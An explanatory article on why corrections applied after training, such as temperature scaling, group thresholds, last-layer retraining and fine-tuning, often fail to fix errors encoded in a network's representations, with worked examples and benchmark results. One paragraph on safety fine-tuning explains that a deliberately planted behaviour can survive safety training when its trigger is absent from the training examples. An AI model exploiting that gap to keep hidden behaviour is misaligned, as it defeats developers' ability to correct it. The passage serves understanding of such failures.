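# Why corrections applied after training often fail to undo errors in learned representations

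## What training leaves in a network and what can be changed afterwards

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose an objective, which is a formula that scores the network's performance on a set of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the score is good. If the objective or the examples are flawed, the trained network will have corresponding flaws. For example, a model meant to grade essays may instead learn to grade their length. Training again from scratch is expensive, so developers often try to repair the finished network. They recalibrate its outputs, refit its final stage, edit its internal activity while it runs, or train it a little further on better examples. Some of these repairs work very well and others barely reduce the error, depending largely on where in the network the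 error lies.

Researchers often call such an error a bias. Here the word means any systematic error that the objective or the training data induced, and social bias is one example. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) distinguish bias from random error, which may distort any single result but "balances out on the average". A bias does not balance out, so averaging more outputs from the same network will not remove it.

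### From input to output

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results on. These results are the layer's activations, and the vector of activations for an input is the network's representation of that input.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, use a notation for image classifiers that suits most other networks too. All the layers before the last compute a function h(x), which turns the input x into a representation. The last layer is linear. It computes Wh(x) + b, one number per class, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants, and the network's answer is the class with the largest number. In a network with a single output, W reduces to one vector w. Leaving the constant aside, the output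 is

score = w·h(x),

that is, each entry of the representation multiplied by its weight in w, and the products added up.

Training adjusts w and h together. The objective gives each example a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. If the last layer is linear and g is the rate at which the loss changes as the score rises, then the loss changes with w at the rate g·h(x) and with h(x) at the rate g·w. So the last layer puts weight on useful features that the representation already contains, while the earlier layers strengthen the features that the last layer already uses. Both parts therefore reinforce a property of the input that proves helpful early in training. Once g is close to zero on the training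 examples, both parts nearly stop changing, even if the network's correct outputs depend on the wrong properties of the input.

### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a representation may encode, such as length or the presence of a topic. The simplest encoding is a direction, a fixed unit vector d for which d·h(x) is large when the feature is strongly present and small when it is not. A learned direction is one that training has made the network use for some property. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require a causal effect: adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it should shift the model's behaviour accordingly. To check whether a feature can be read from a representation, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the representation without changing the network.

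Networks represent some features as directions, but not all. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of both kinds. Language models encode sentiment along a line, for example, but arrange the days of the week in a circle. Whether researchers find a direction can also depend on how they define the feature. In one case from the survey, linear probes of a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello distinguished white from black stones with only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for "my" stones against "your" stones reached 99% in the fourth of the model's seven layers. The model had encoded the board relative to the player, so anyone who stopped at the first probe would have wrongly concluded that the information was hard to extract, and someone designing a correction could make the same mistake.

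A network can also represent features very unequally even when it has learned them equally well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy (linear) and one hard (highly nonlinear). It reported both perfectly on held-out examples, yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for about 5%. This gap arises partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and training the network on the hard feature beforehand narrowed it. It also arises because a nonlinear feature can be computed in several inequivalent ways, which spreads its signal over more dimensions. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found that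 how common a feature is in the data has similar effects. A repair that targets the directions with the most variation will therefore tend to find easy or common features, which may not be the ones that matter.

A faint feature is still usable, as the hard feature shows, but training can also remove a distinction from the representation almost entirely. Papyan and colleagues kept training image classifiers that no longer made errors on the training set. Across seven datasets and three families of network, the representations of all training images in a class converged towards the class average. Training rewarded only predicting the right class, and differences within a class, such as those between two breeds labelled "dog", faded, leaving much less information for anyone who later needs them.

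### An error in the weights or an error in the representation

For example, suppose a network should score answers by their quality q, but longer answers were usually better in its training data, so length ℓ also predicted the label. Take two answers on the same topic t. One is short and good, with q = 3 and ℓ = 1. The other is long and poor, with q = 1 and ℓ = 3.

In network A, the representation is h(x) = (q, ℓ) and training has set w = (1, 1), so both answers score 4. The error is entirely in w. Changing w to (1, 0) gives the correct scores, 3 and 1.

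In network B the representation is h(x) = (q + ℓ, t) and w = (1, 0). Both answers again score 4, so the scores on this pair don't distinguish B from A. But in B the two answers have the same representation, (4, t). Because the error is in h, changing w cannot separate the answers, and neither can replacing w with a more complex function of h(x).

Training has dropped quality entirely from network C's representation, leaving h(x) = (ℓ, t). With w = (1, 0), the long, poor answer scores 3 and the other answer scores 1.

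Features in real networks are partly mixed and partly recoverable, but errors mostly confined to w do occur. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied image classifiers that relied on backgrounds to identify birds. The networks had learned the features of the birds quite well, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background. The background is a spurious feature here, meaning one that predicts the training label but is not what the label is meant to measure.

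### What a correction may change

A post-hoc correction is any change made after the main training run to remove an error that the run left behind. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use the term only for methods that involve no further training. The wider definition used here includes further training, so that everything a developer might try can be compared. The table sorts the options into four levels by how deep into the network they go, and gives the result of each on the three invented networks.

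| Correction | Works from | Changes | A: h = (q, ℓ) | B: h = (q + ℓ, t) | C: h = (ℓ, t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output correction | the score and a measured length | the score | repairs | repairs | fails |
| Last-layer retraining | h(x) and new labels | w | repairs | fails | fails |
| Activation edit (deleting the length direction) | h(x) | h(x), while the model runs | repairs | fails | fails |
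| Fine-tuning | x and new labels | any of the weights | can repair | can repair | can repair |

The output correction in the first row repairs network B, even though it is the shallowest of the four, because it uses a separate measurement of length. Subtracting length from the two scores of 4 gives 3 and 1, so the measurement supplies the information the representation had lost. This works only when the error is a simple sum with a known size, which real errors seldom are. Without the measurement, an output correction fails even on network A, because all it has is two identical 4s. On network C, subtracting length leaves zero for both answers.

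Deleting a direction d means replacing h with h − (d·h)d, which removes whatever the representation held along d. In network A, the length direction is (0, 1), and deleting it leaves (q, 0), so the old w now gives the right scores. In network B, the only direction that carries length also carries quality, so deleting it removes both. Length is entangled in network B, meaning that its direction also holds information the model needs.

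Fine-tuning, which is further training of some or all of the weights, can rebuild h because it starts from the input, where the evidence of quality is still intact. This is why every entry in its row is "can repair". Whether it does rebuild h depends on the new examples. If the longer answers in them are still the better ones, the network already gets most of the examples right, so g stays small and the weights that encode length hardly change.

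A correction can work only if the material it works from still contains the information needed for the right answer, and if it can change the part that is wrong. Last-layer retraining on network B fails the first condition. A correction can also fail the second, when all the information is available but it adjusts the wrong thing.

### Sparse autoencoders, reward models and safety fine-tuning

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that researchers train on the activations of another model in order to find out which features it represents. As Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out, an SAE rewrites an activation vector a as

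a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction of length one and each fᵢ is a strength that is zero or positive. One direction together with its strength is a latent. The dictionary holds many more latents than a has entries, but only a few should be active on any input; the average number active is called L0. Training cannot minimise that count by gradient descent, because the count does not change smoothly. The standard objective therefore adds up two terms, the squared error of the reconstruction and λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), a penalty on the total strength, with λ setting the balance. The penalty switches most latents off, but it also leaves the active ones too weak, an error known as shrinkage. Rescaling the strengths afterwards seems the obvious remedy, though Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that it may not be enough if the same penalty has also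 left the directions wrong.

A reward model scores a language model's responses according to human preferences. Developers usually build one by taking a trained language model, removing the layer that predicts the next word and putting a single linear layer in its place, so that the reward for response y to prompt x is r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b. This is the invented example at full scale. In *CRISP* (2026), for instance, w starts out random and training then adjusts both w and the whole network beneath it, so flawed preference data can leave errors in either. The data consist of pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns rewards into a probability of preference:

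P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only the difference between two rewards counts, since a constant added to both cancels out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, so the labels can mislead. A label also records which response won but not why, which *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) connects with the learning of surface correlations. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a reward model that scored two answers about the function of mitochondria. A short, correct answer got 1.23 and a long, incorrect one got −0.92, which by the formula is a preference of about 90%. These scores don't show whether the model responded to correctness or brevity.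 Training on such a pair would also do little to teach the difference, because a pair's effect on the weights is proportional to one minus the predicted probability and so shrinks as the model becomes confident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a way of concentrating on hard examples, but it also means that a pair the model already ranks correctly by length does little to make it learn anything else. In practice, the familiar bias is towards long answers. Developers use the finished reward model to pick the best of several responses or to train another language model, called the policy, so its errors can pass into the systems that people use.

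Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's post-training meant to stop harmful behaviour, for example by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. Post-training follows pretraining, the first and by far the largest run, in which the model learns to predict general text and picks up abilities and habits that nobody selected one by one. The post-training stages shape the model's behaviour, often with the help of a reward model. Safety fine-tuning belongs in the last row of the table because it can in principle change any weight, and so reach an error anywhere in the network. But gradient descent changes a weight only when the training examples produce a gradient for it. Barez and colleagues give this as the likely reason why a deliberately planted behaviour can survive safety training. If the behaviour's trigger never appears in the training examples, the model already behaves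 well on all of them, so there is very little gradient to remove the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

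## What adjusting a model's outputs can and cannot repair

Output corrections change only a model's score, so they take little compute and need no access to the weights. They also work very well for the common problem of a model that gives good answers but is too confident in them.

### Temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Language models tend to be fairly well calibrated after pretraining and to become overconfident during post-training.

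The standard remedy, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017, is temperature scaling. A network's last layer produces a number zᵢ for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all of them by the same positive constant T:

softmax(z/T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Developers choose the T that makes the correct answers in a labelled sample as probable as possible. The correction raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 98%, the odds are 49 to 1. With T = 2 they become 7 to 1, which is a confidence of 87.5%. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The largest zᵢ stays the largest, so the model's answers never change.

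Adjusting this single number can remove most of the calibration error. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, tested post-trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that temperature scaling cut the error from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. They also chose T without labels, using the pretrained version of the same model as a reference, which reduced the errors to 2.9% and 2.4%.

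Their layer-by-layer comparison of the two versions suggests why such a simple correction works. When both versions gave the same answer, their intermediate predictions stayed close together, and post-training had mainly inflated the final confidence. When the answers differed, the predictions diverged sharply at some intermediate layer. Adjusting the temperature can lower the confidence in both cases. But when the answers differ, post-training has changed the computation that produces the answer, and if the new answer is wrong, adjusting the temperature won't correct it.

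A single temperature can also correct only a model's average overconfidence, which varies with the kind of question. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured the effect of this variation on four post-trained models. On a collection of exam-style questions, a Llama-3.1 model had a calibration error of 0.178 without correction. Fitting the temperature on the same collection reduced the error to 0.022, but fitting it on general question-answering data raised it to 0.251. The temperature fitted on general data also worsened calibration in a second model, but improved it in the other two.

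Jin and colleagues propose fine-tuning the weights instead, with an objective that favours less concentrated predictions. Under the same shift in data, this lowered the error of all four models, and the Llama model's error fell to 0.105. But when the data matched, adjusting only the temperature gave a lower error on every model. Fine-tuning under the shift also lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by about eight percentage points, which adjusting the temperature cannot do. A developer who only wants calibrated probabilities, and has labelled examples that match the data the model will be used on, has little reason to change the weights.

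### Why rescaling cannot reorder scores

When a model produces a single score, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which fits the slope and offset of an S-shaped curve, are both monotone recalibrations. They change the number attached to each answer but never move a lower score above a higher one.

The order of scores matters whenever people use them to choose, for example to decide which answers to trust without checking. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), Luo, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions correctly, and had it state a confidence with each answer. They then gave it medical exam questions and looked for a confidence threshold above which at least 75% of its answers were right. The model answered fewer than 60% of all the questions correctly, and only 66.6% of those where its stated confidence was highest,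 so no threshold reached the target.

The best-fitting temperature was about 47.9, an extreme value, and it compressed stated confidences of 0.5 to 1.0 into the range from 0.50 to 0.62. The most confident answers were still the same ones, and 66.6% of them were still right. The original confidences had provided very little information about which answers were right. On questions from the training task that three differently trained versions of the model all got right or all got wrong, this version's average confidence was 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong.

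Further training did change the order. A version rewarded for ranking correct answers above wrong ones reached 78.9% on the medical questions, although it met the threshold on only 3% of them. On tasks like those in training, this version was less well calibrated than one trained for calibration, with a calibration error of 0.24 against 0.05, but its most confident tenth of answers was right more often, 66.0% of the time against 53.5%. Calibration and ranking are different goals. For example, a model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing between answers.

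With three or more possible answers, temperature scaling preserves the order of the answers within each question but can change which question has the more confident answer. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for one question and 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01 for another. With T = 2, the top probabilities become about 0.46 and 0.49, so the second question now has the more confident answer. This can happen because each rescaled top probability depends on all the original probabilities for that question, not only the top one.

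### The information limit

A correction need not be monotone. It can reorder scores, merge them or add random noise, but one limit applies to all such functions. Let Y be the truth, S the model's output and g any function. The mutual information I(Y; S) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning S reduces uncertainty about Y. Then

I(Y; g(S)) ≤ I(Y; S).

g(S) cannot hold more information about Y than S does, because anyone who has S can compute g(S). This is the data processing inequality, and it still holds if g adds noise unrelated to Y. Temperature scaling of a single score keeps all the information, since anyone who knows T can reverse it, but rounding a probability to a yes or a no usually loses some.

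To get past this limit, a correction needs a second measurement, A. The limit then becomes I(Y; S, A), which may be much higher. This is how subtracting a separately measured length repaired the invented network B. Fairness researchers have studied such corrections most closely, with membership of a social group as A.

### Equalized odds and derived predictors

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. Y is 1 for those who would repay and 0 for the rest, A is the applicant's group, and X is everything else in the application. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a condition called equalized odds: given Y, the prediction Ŷ must be independent of A. For yes-or-no predictions and two groups this means

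P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Among people who would repay, both groups have the same chance of a loan, and the same is true among people who would not repay. The groups may still receive loans at different overall rates if they repay at different rates.

Hardt and colleagues wanted to impose this condition without retraining the model. They define a derived predictor as a function of only the model's score R and the attribute A, possibly with some randomness, so it does not use X directly. In practice, the predictor accepts applicants whose score passes a threshold that depends on their group. If no pair of fixed thresholds gives equal rates, or only a poor pair does, it can choose at random between two thresholds within a group.

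### An example where correction fails, and where it succeeds

Whether such a correction works depends on what information the score retains. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed an example where it fails completely. In one version, half of all cases have Y = 1, the protected attribute A matches Y 95% of the time, and a legitimate signal X matches Y 90% of the time. A and X are independent given Y.

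Since A is the stronger evidence, the most accurate yes-or-no predictor follows A whenever A and X disagree. Its output is therefore always the same as A, so it is right 95% of the time and ignores X.

To correct these predictions, a derived predictor can use only the prediction and the attribute, which here are the same, so it can only choose how often to predict 1 in each group. Within a group, that rate is the same whether Y is 0 or 1. Equalized odds then forces the two groups' rates to be equal, so the prediction is unrelated to Y and is right 50% of the time. Predicting X would have satisfied equalized odds without any correction, because X is independent of A given Y, and it would have been right 90% of the time.

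The prediction Ŷ = A holds about 0.71 bits of information about Y, more than the 0.53 bits in X, so the information limit alone does not explain this failure. The problem is that all of that information comes from group membership, which cannot serve as evidence under equalized odds. Within each group, the prediction is constant and holds no information about who will repay.

The outcome is quite different if the model outputs probabilities. The odds that Y = 1 start even. They are multiplied by 19 if A = 1 and divided by 19 if A = 0, then multiplied by 9 if X = 1 and divided by 9 if X = 0. The four combinations of A and X therefore give four different scores.

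| A | X | Share of cases | Score: P(Y = 1) | Most accurate yes-or-no answer | Threshold for the group | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 43% | 0.994 | yes | 0.8 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 7% | 0.679 | yes | 0.8 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 7% | 0.321 | no | 0.2 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 43% | 0.006 | no | 0.2 | no |

Anyone who knows A can recover X from the score. Setting the threshold at 0.8 for one group and 0.2 for the other makes the corrected answer equal X. This answer satisfies equalized odds and is right 90% of the time, the highest accuracy possible under that condition. Accuracy falls from 95% because of the condition, so retraining the model would not avoid the drop. The scores carry about 0.83 bits of information about Y, and the correction needs the 0.12 bits that would be lost by rounding the scores to yes or no.

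Hardt and colleagues had proved that this works in general if R is the true probability that Y = 1 given X and A. Someone who has only R and A can imitate any predictor that uses X and satisfies equalized odds. They draw a random X from the cases with the same R and A, then make the prediction that the original predictor would make for that X. Once R is known, X holds no further information about Y, so the imitation has the same error rates in each group as the original. Hardt and colleagues also showed that a score close to the true probability gives a corrected predictor close to the best one, and they bounded the loss.

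Woodworth and colleagues accept this result but doubt that it helps much in practice, since no finite amount of data yields the true probabilities. Even with unlimited data, a classifier trained with hinge loss, a common objective, outputs A alone, as in the failed case.

A restriction on the kind of model can cause the same problem when the output is a probability. Suppose the model must be linear and may use only one input. If it is trained to minimise squared error, it will use A and output 0.95 or 0.05. These outputs contain no information about X, so the best correction is to output 0.5 for everyone, with a squared error of 0.25. A model of the same kind that used X would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 0.09. Woodworth and colleagues prove a similar failure for linear models with a cap on the total size of their weights, if both signals are somewhat noisier.

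They conclude that training should take the condition into account, but they still correct outputs afterwards. Their procedure trains a model on half the data under an approximate version of the condition, then uses the other half to correct the remaining disparity. If the error rates of the two groups differ by at most α after training, this correction adds at most α to the overall error. They also describe a weaker condition, which restricts only the correlations between prediction, attribute and outcome. For linear models trained on squared error, correcting the output after training to meet this weaker condition gives the same predictor as training with it.

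### The dispute over post-processing

Fairness researchers call output corrections post-processing, and for some years many assumed that methods reaching deeper into the model would do better. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (Savani, White and Govindarajulu, 2020) compared three output corrections with methods that change a trained network's weights. The simplest weight-changing method multiplied every weight by a random number close to 1, repeated this many times and kept the best result. A more elaborate one trained a second network to estimate the first network's bias on small batches of examples, then used the estimates to guide fine-tuning. Each method's score was its balanced accuracy if the remaining bias was below 0.05, and zero otherwise.

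The weight-level methods did clearly better than the output corrections on three tabular datasets and a collection of face photographs. Savani and colleagues caution that their methods optimised the score used in the comparison, while each output correction minimised its own measure of bias, and that methods that can change the weights are more powerful to begin with. When they trained the same network from ten random starting points, its bias varied about ten times as much as its accuracy, so how well a method appears to work can depend on the network it starts from.

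Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair to output corrections. Competing methods often started from different base models, some more accurate than others. Researchers also tended to require exact equality between groups from output corrections while allowing other methods small differences. This second problem may well affect the 2020 comparison, which permitted a bias of 0.05.

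To compare methods on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt take each fairness-trained model and choose new thresholds for each group solely to maximise accuracy. This step, called unprocessing, shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They then take the model with the most accurate scores and correct its output for each permitted level of disparity. They trained 11,000 models across six tabular datasets, most from US census surveys. In every case, the corrected model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within statistical error.

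On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. So these methods could help by producing better scores, which could then be used with a simple choice of thresholds. Training with one of these methods took about ten times as long as training the ordinary model.

This result does not refute the example of Woodworth and colleagues. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such cases did not arise in their study because its best models, built from many decision trees, probably produce scores close to the true probabilities on tabular data. The disagreement is therefore about how much information a real model's output retains. For census tables with hundreds of thousands of rows or more, the evidence strongly favours output corrections. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where a network has to build its own features and may keep only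 those that serve its training objective. Output corrections may work less well there, since the medical question-answering model's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Even when the output lacks information, the network's representation may still hold it, and last-layer retraining can then use it.

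## When retraining the last layer is enough

A network that gives wrong answers may still have computed the information needed for correct ones. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, so a network can do well by recognising water. Only 240 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

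A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, meaning its lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised this to 93.7%. A network trained on data where bird and background were unrelated did only slightly better on the grey images, at 94.7%. Even a network trained without any images that mismatched bird and background, which scored 38.4% with the backgrounds in place, reached 94% without them.

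All these networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds about equally well, but they differed in how much the background affected their output. The output for a whole image was roughly the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, so a misleading background could outweigh a correctly recognised bird. As in the invented network A, only the last layer's weights were wrong.

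### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their correction deep feature reweighting. It has four steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others, so that h(x) no longer changes.
3. Take a small set of new examples in which every group is equally common, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and compute h(x) for each.
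4. Fit a new last layer to these representations by logistic regression, with a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

The last layer was retrained on ten random balanced subsets, and the resulting weights were averaged. These subsets can be small. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the smallest of six groups had 613 validation examples, so each balanced subset held 613 pairs from each group, or 3,678 in total, compared with about 206,000 in the training set.

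The table gives results on four benchmarks. It also includes group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss of the worst-performing group and needs a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, group DRO | Average accuracy, ordinary → new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
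| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or neither | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | whether a comment is toxic | mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

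Retraining only the last layer did about as well as training the whole network with group labels, except on MultiNLI, where it scored three points lower. Average accuracy dropped because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature helps.

Retraining more than the last layer gave worse results. When Kirichenko and colleagues reinitialised every layer and trained only on the balanced validation data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6%. A few hundred or a few thousand examples are enough to choose weights for existing features, but far too few to learn the features from scratch.

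Retraining the last layer also helped networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in which nobody had planted the spurious features. In a test with nine broad classes of object, a last layer fitted on ordinary photographs correctly classified 92% of objects shown against black but only 86% of objects on randomly swapped backgrounds. Refitting it on images with swapped backgrounds raised accuracy on black backgrounds, swapped backgrounds and objects placed in front of paintings. If half of the refitting images were ordinary photographs, accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly fell.

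Retraining the last layer worked less well against texture bias. When an object's shape suggests one class and its surface texture another, ImageNet classifiers mostly follow the texture. The original network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. A new last layer, fitted on images whose texture had been scrambled by style transfer, raised this to 34.0% but cut accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%. A whole network trained from scratch on the scrambled images followed the shape 81.4% of the time. The gap was much smaller when the training set mixed scrambled and ordinary images. The new last layer then followed the shape 30.6% of the time, and the whole network 34.7%. The ImageNet representation evidently contains some information about shape, but much less than a network can learn when texture doesn't help it classify images.

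### Better features or better weights

Group DRO changes every layer, so its advantage over ordinary training could come from better features or from better weights on the same features. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) separated the two by fitting a new last layer to each network on the same balanced data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With new last layers, it was 91.1% for ordinary training and 90.0% for group DRO. Across six datasets, including chest X-rays and satellite images, no specialised method kept a lead of more than one or two points, which suggests that these methods had mostly improved the last-layer weights.

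Pretraining and network design affected the features much more. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA by starting from ConvNeXt, a stronger pretrained image model, and using ordinary training and a new last layer.

The balanced data are essential, although this was in doubt for a time after researchers reported in 2023 that a new last layer helped even when fitted on held-out data as unbalanced as the training set. If so, a developer could correct a spurious feature without knowing what it was. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, some of the same researchers first suspected that the reason was neural collapse, the convergence that Papyan and colleagues had observed in training images (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). Held-out examples do not collapse, so they might give a fairer picture of the features. But on four benchmarks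 the training representations had not collapsed either, even after more than three times the usual training.

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for retraining the last layer. Retraining generally helped only if its data were better balanced than the original training data. Worst-group accuracy was then close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio. MultiNLI was a partial exception, since accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Methods that appear to need no group labels balanced the groups indirectly. One, for example, gives extra weight to examples the original network got wrong, which come disproportionately from minority groups.

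This changes the explanation but does not weaken the main result. Refitting the last layer can find the right feature only if someone supplies examples in which the spurious feature fails to predict the label, or a way to identify such examples. Given those examples, refitting the last layer gives most of the improvement that using them in full training would have given.

### Signal and noise

A new last layer can change how much a feature counts but not how clearly the representation encodes it. Suppose the value along one direction is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the classes are equally common, the best rule is to predict the class from the sign. This rule fails when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens 2.3% of the time.

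Now suppose training has left a signal of only ±0.1, with the same noise (standard deviation 0.5). Noise of the opposite sign causes an error whenever it exceeds 0.2 standard deviations, which happens 42% of the time. Multiplying the direction by ten restores the signal to ±1 but raises the noise's standard deviation to 5, so the error rate is still 42%. Any other feature that varies along the same direction has the same effect as random noise.

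The last layer can, however, add directions together. If a hundred directions each carried a signal of ±0.1, and the noise in each was independent, their sum would have a signal of ±10 and noise of 5. The error would be back to 2.3%. In general, if the two class averages are +μ and −μ and the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the lowest error any last layer can reach is

Φ(−√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)),

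where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a single direction the square root is just the signal divided by the noise. Rescaling or rotating the representation changes μ and Σ together and leaves this number the same. More complex functions of h(x) do no better in this case, and in every case the information limit on outputs applies to representations too.

A feature is badly weighted if its signal is strong but the last layer gives it the wrong weight, and missing if its signal, across all directions together, is too weak for any weight to make it useful. Real features can fall anywhere between the two. A practical way to measure where a feature falls is to retrain the last layer and see how much accuracy on balanced data improves.

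On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer was enough for the networks in the table, which had been pretrained on ImageNet, but not for networks trained from scratch. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights, worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and a new last layer raised it only to 53.9%. They point out that Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, too few for a network to learn good bird features without pretraining. On the much larger CelebA, retraining the last layer of a network without pretraining still raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

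### A distinction that training never needed

More data would not have helped in an experiment from *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023). Each image combined a handwritten digit from MNIST with a photograph of an automobile, truck, cat or dog from CIFAR-10, and the label was the class of the photograph. In training, one digit appeared only with automobiles and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. A network that identified the digit therefore only had to tell vehicles from animals, and never had to tell automobiles from trucks.

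The network's accuracy was 49.24% on a test set in which any digit could appear with any photograph. When dogs appeared with the digit that had accompanied cats in training, the network classified 99% of them as cats. Training a new last layer on data like the test set raised accuracy to 68.12%, well short of the 87.75% reached by a network trained on the photographs alone.

Almost all the errors were confusions between classes in the same category. The original network distinguished vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time, the corrected one 97.55% and the one trained on photographs 98.30%. Dividing each network's overall accuracy by these figures gives how often it chose the right class once it had the right category, which was 51%, 70% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining the last layer therefore closed about half the gap between the original network and the one trained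 on photographs.

Training may have contributed little even to this half. In a similar two-class experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on digits alone, then fitted a new last layer to distinguish cars from trucks. The resulting classifier was right 61.4% of the time. Networks trained on digits and vehicles together did about the same with a new last layer if the digit had always predicted the label. But when the digit had predicted it 99% of the time, a new last layer brought accuracy close to that of a network trained without the digits.

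In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) offer an explanation for this sharp change between 99% and 100%. They trained small networks on lists of +1s and −1s. The label was the product of certain entries, and the spurious feature was the product of a smaller number of other entries, which made it easier to learn. The label and the spurious feature agreed with probability λ.

Suppose the network has learned the spurious feature and predicts accordingly, with confidence λ. The size of g, the rate at which the loss changes with the score, is one minus the probability given to the correct label. In the share λ of examples where the spurious feature is right, g has size 1 − λ. In the remaining 1 − λ, it has size λ. The average is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with ½ when the spurious feature is useless, so the gradient that teaches the right feature shrinks by a factor of

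4λ(1 − λ).

This is 0.36 for a correlation of 90%, 0.04 for one of 99%, and zero for a perfect one. At 99%, learning starts about 25 times more slowly, but Qiu and colleagues found that with unlimited data the network still learned the right feature completely. With a perfect correlation, once the network relies fully on the spurious feature, the data provides no signal for learning anything else.

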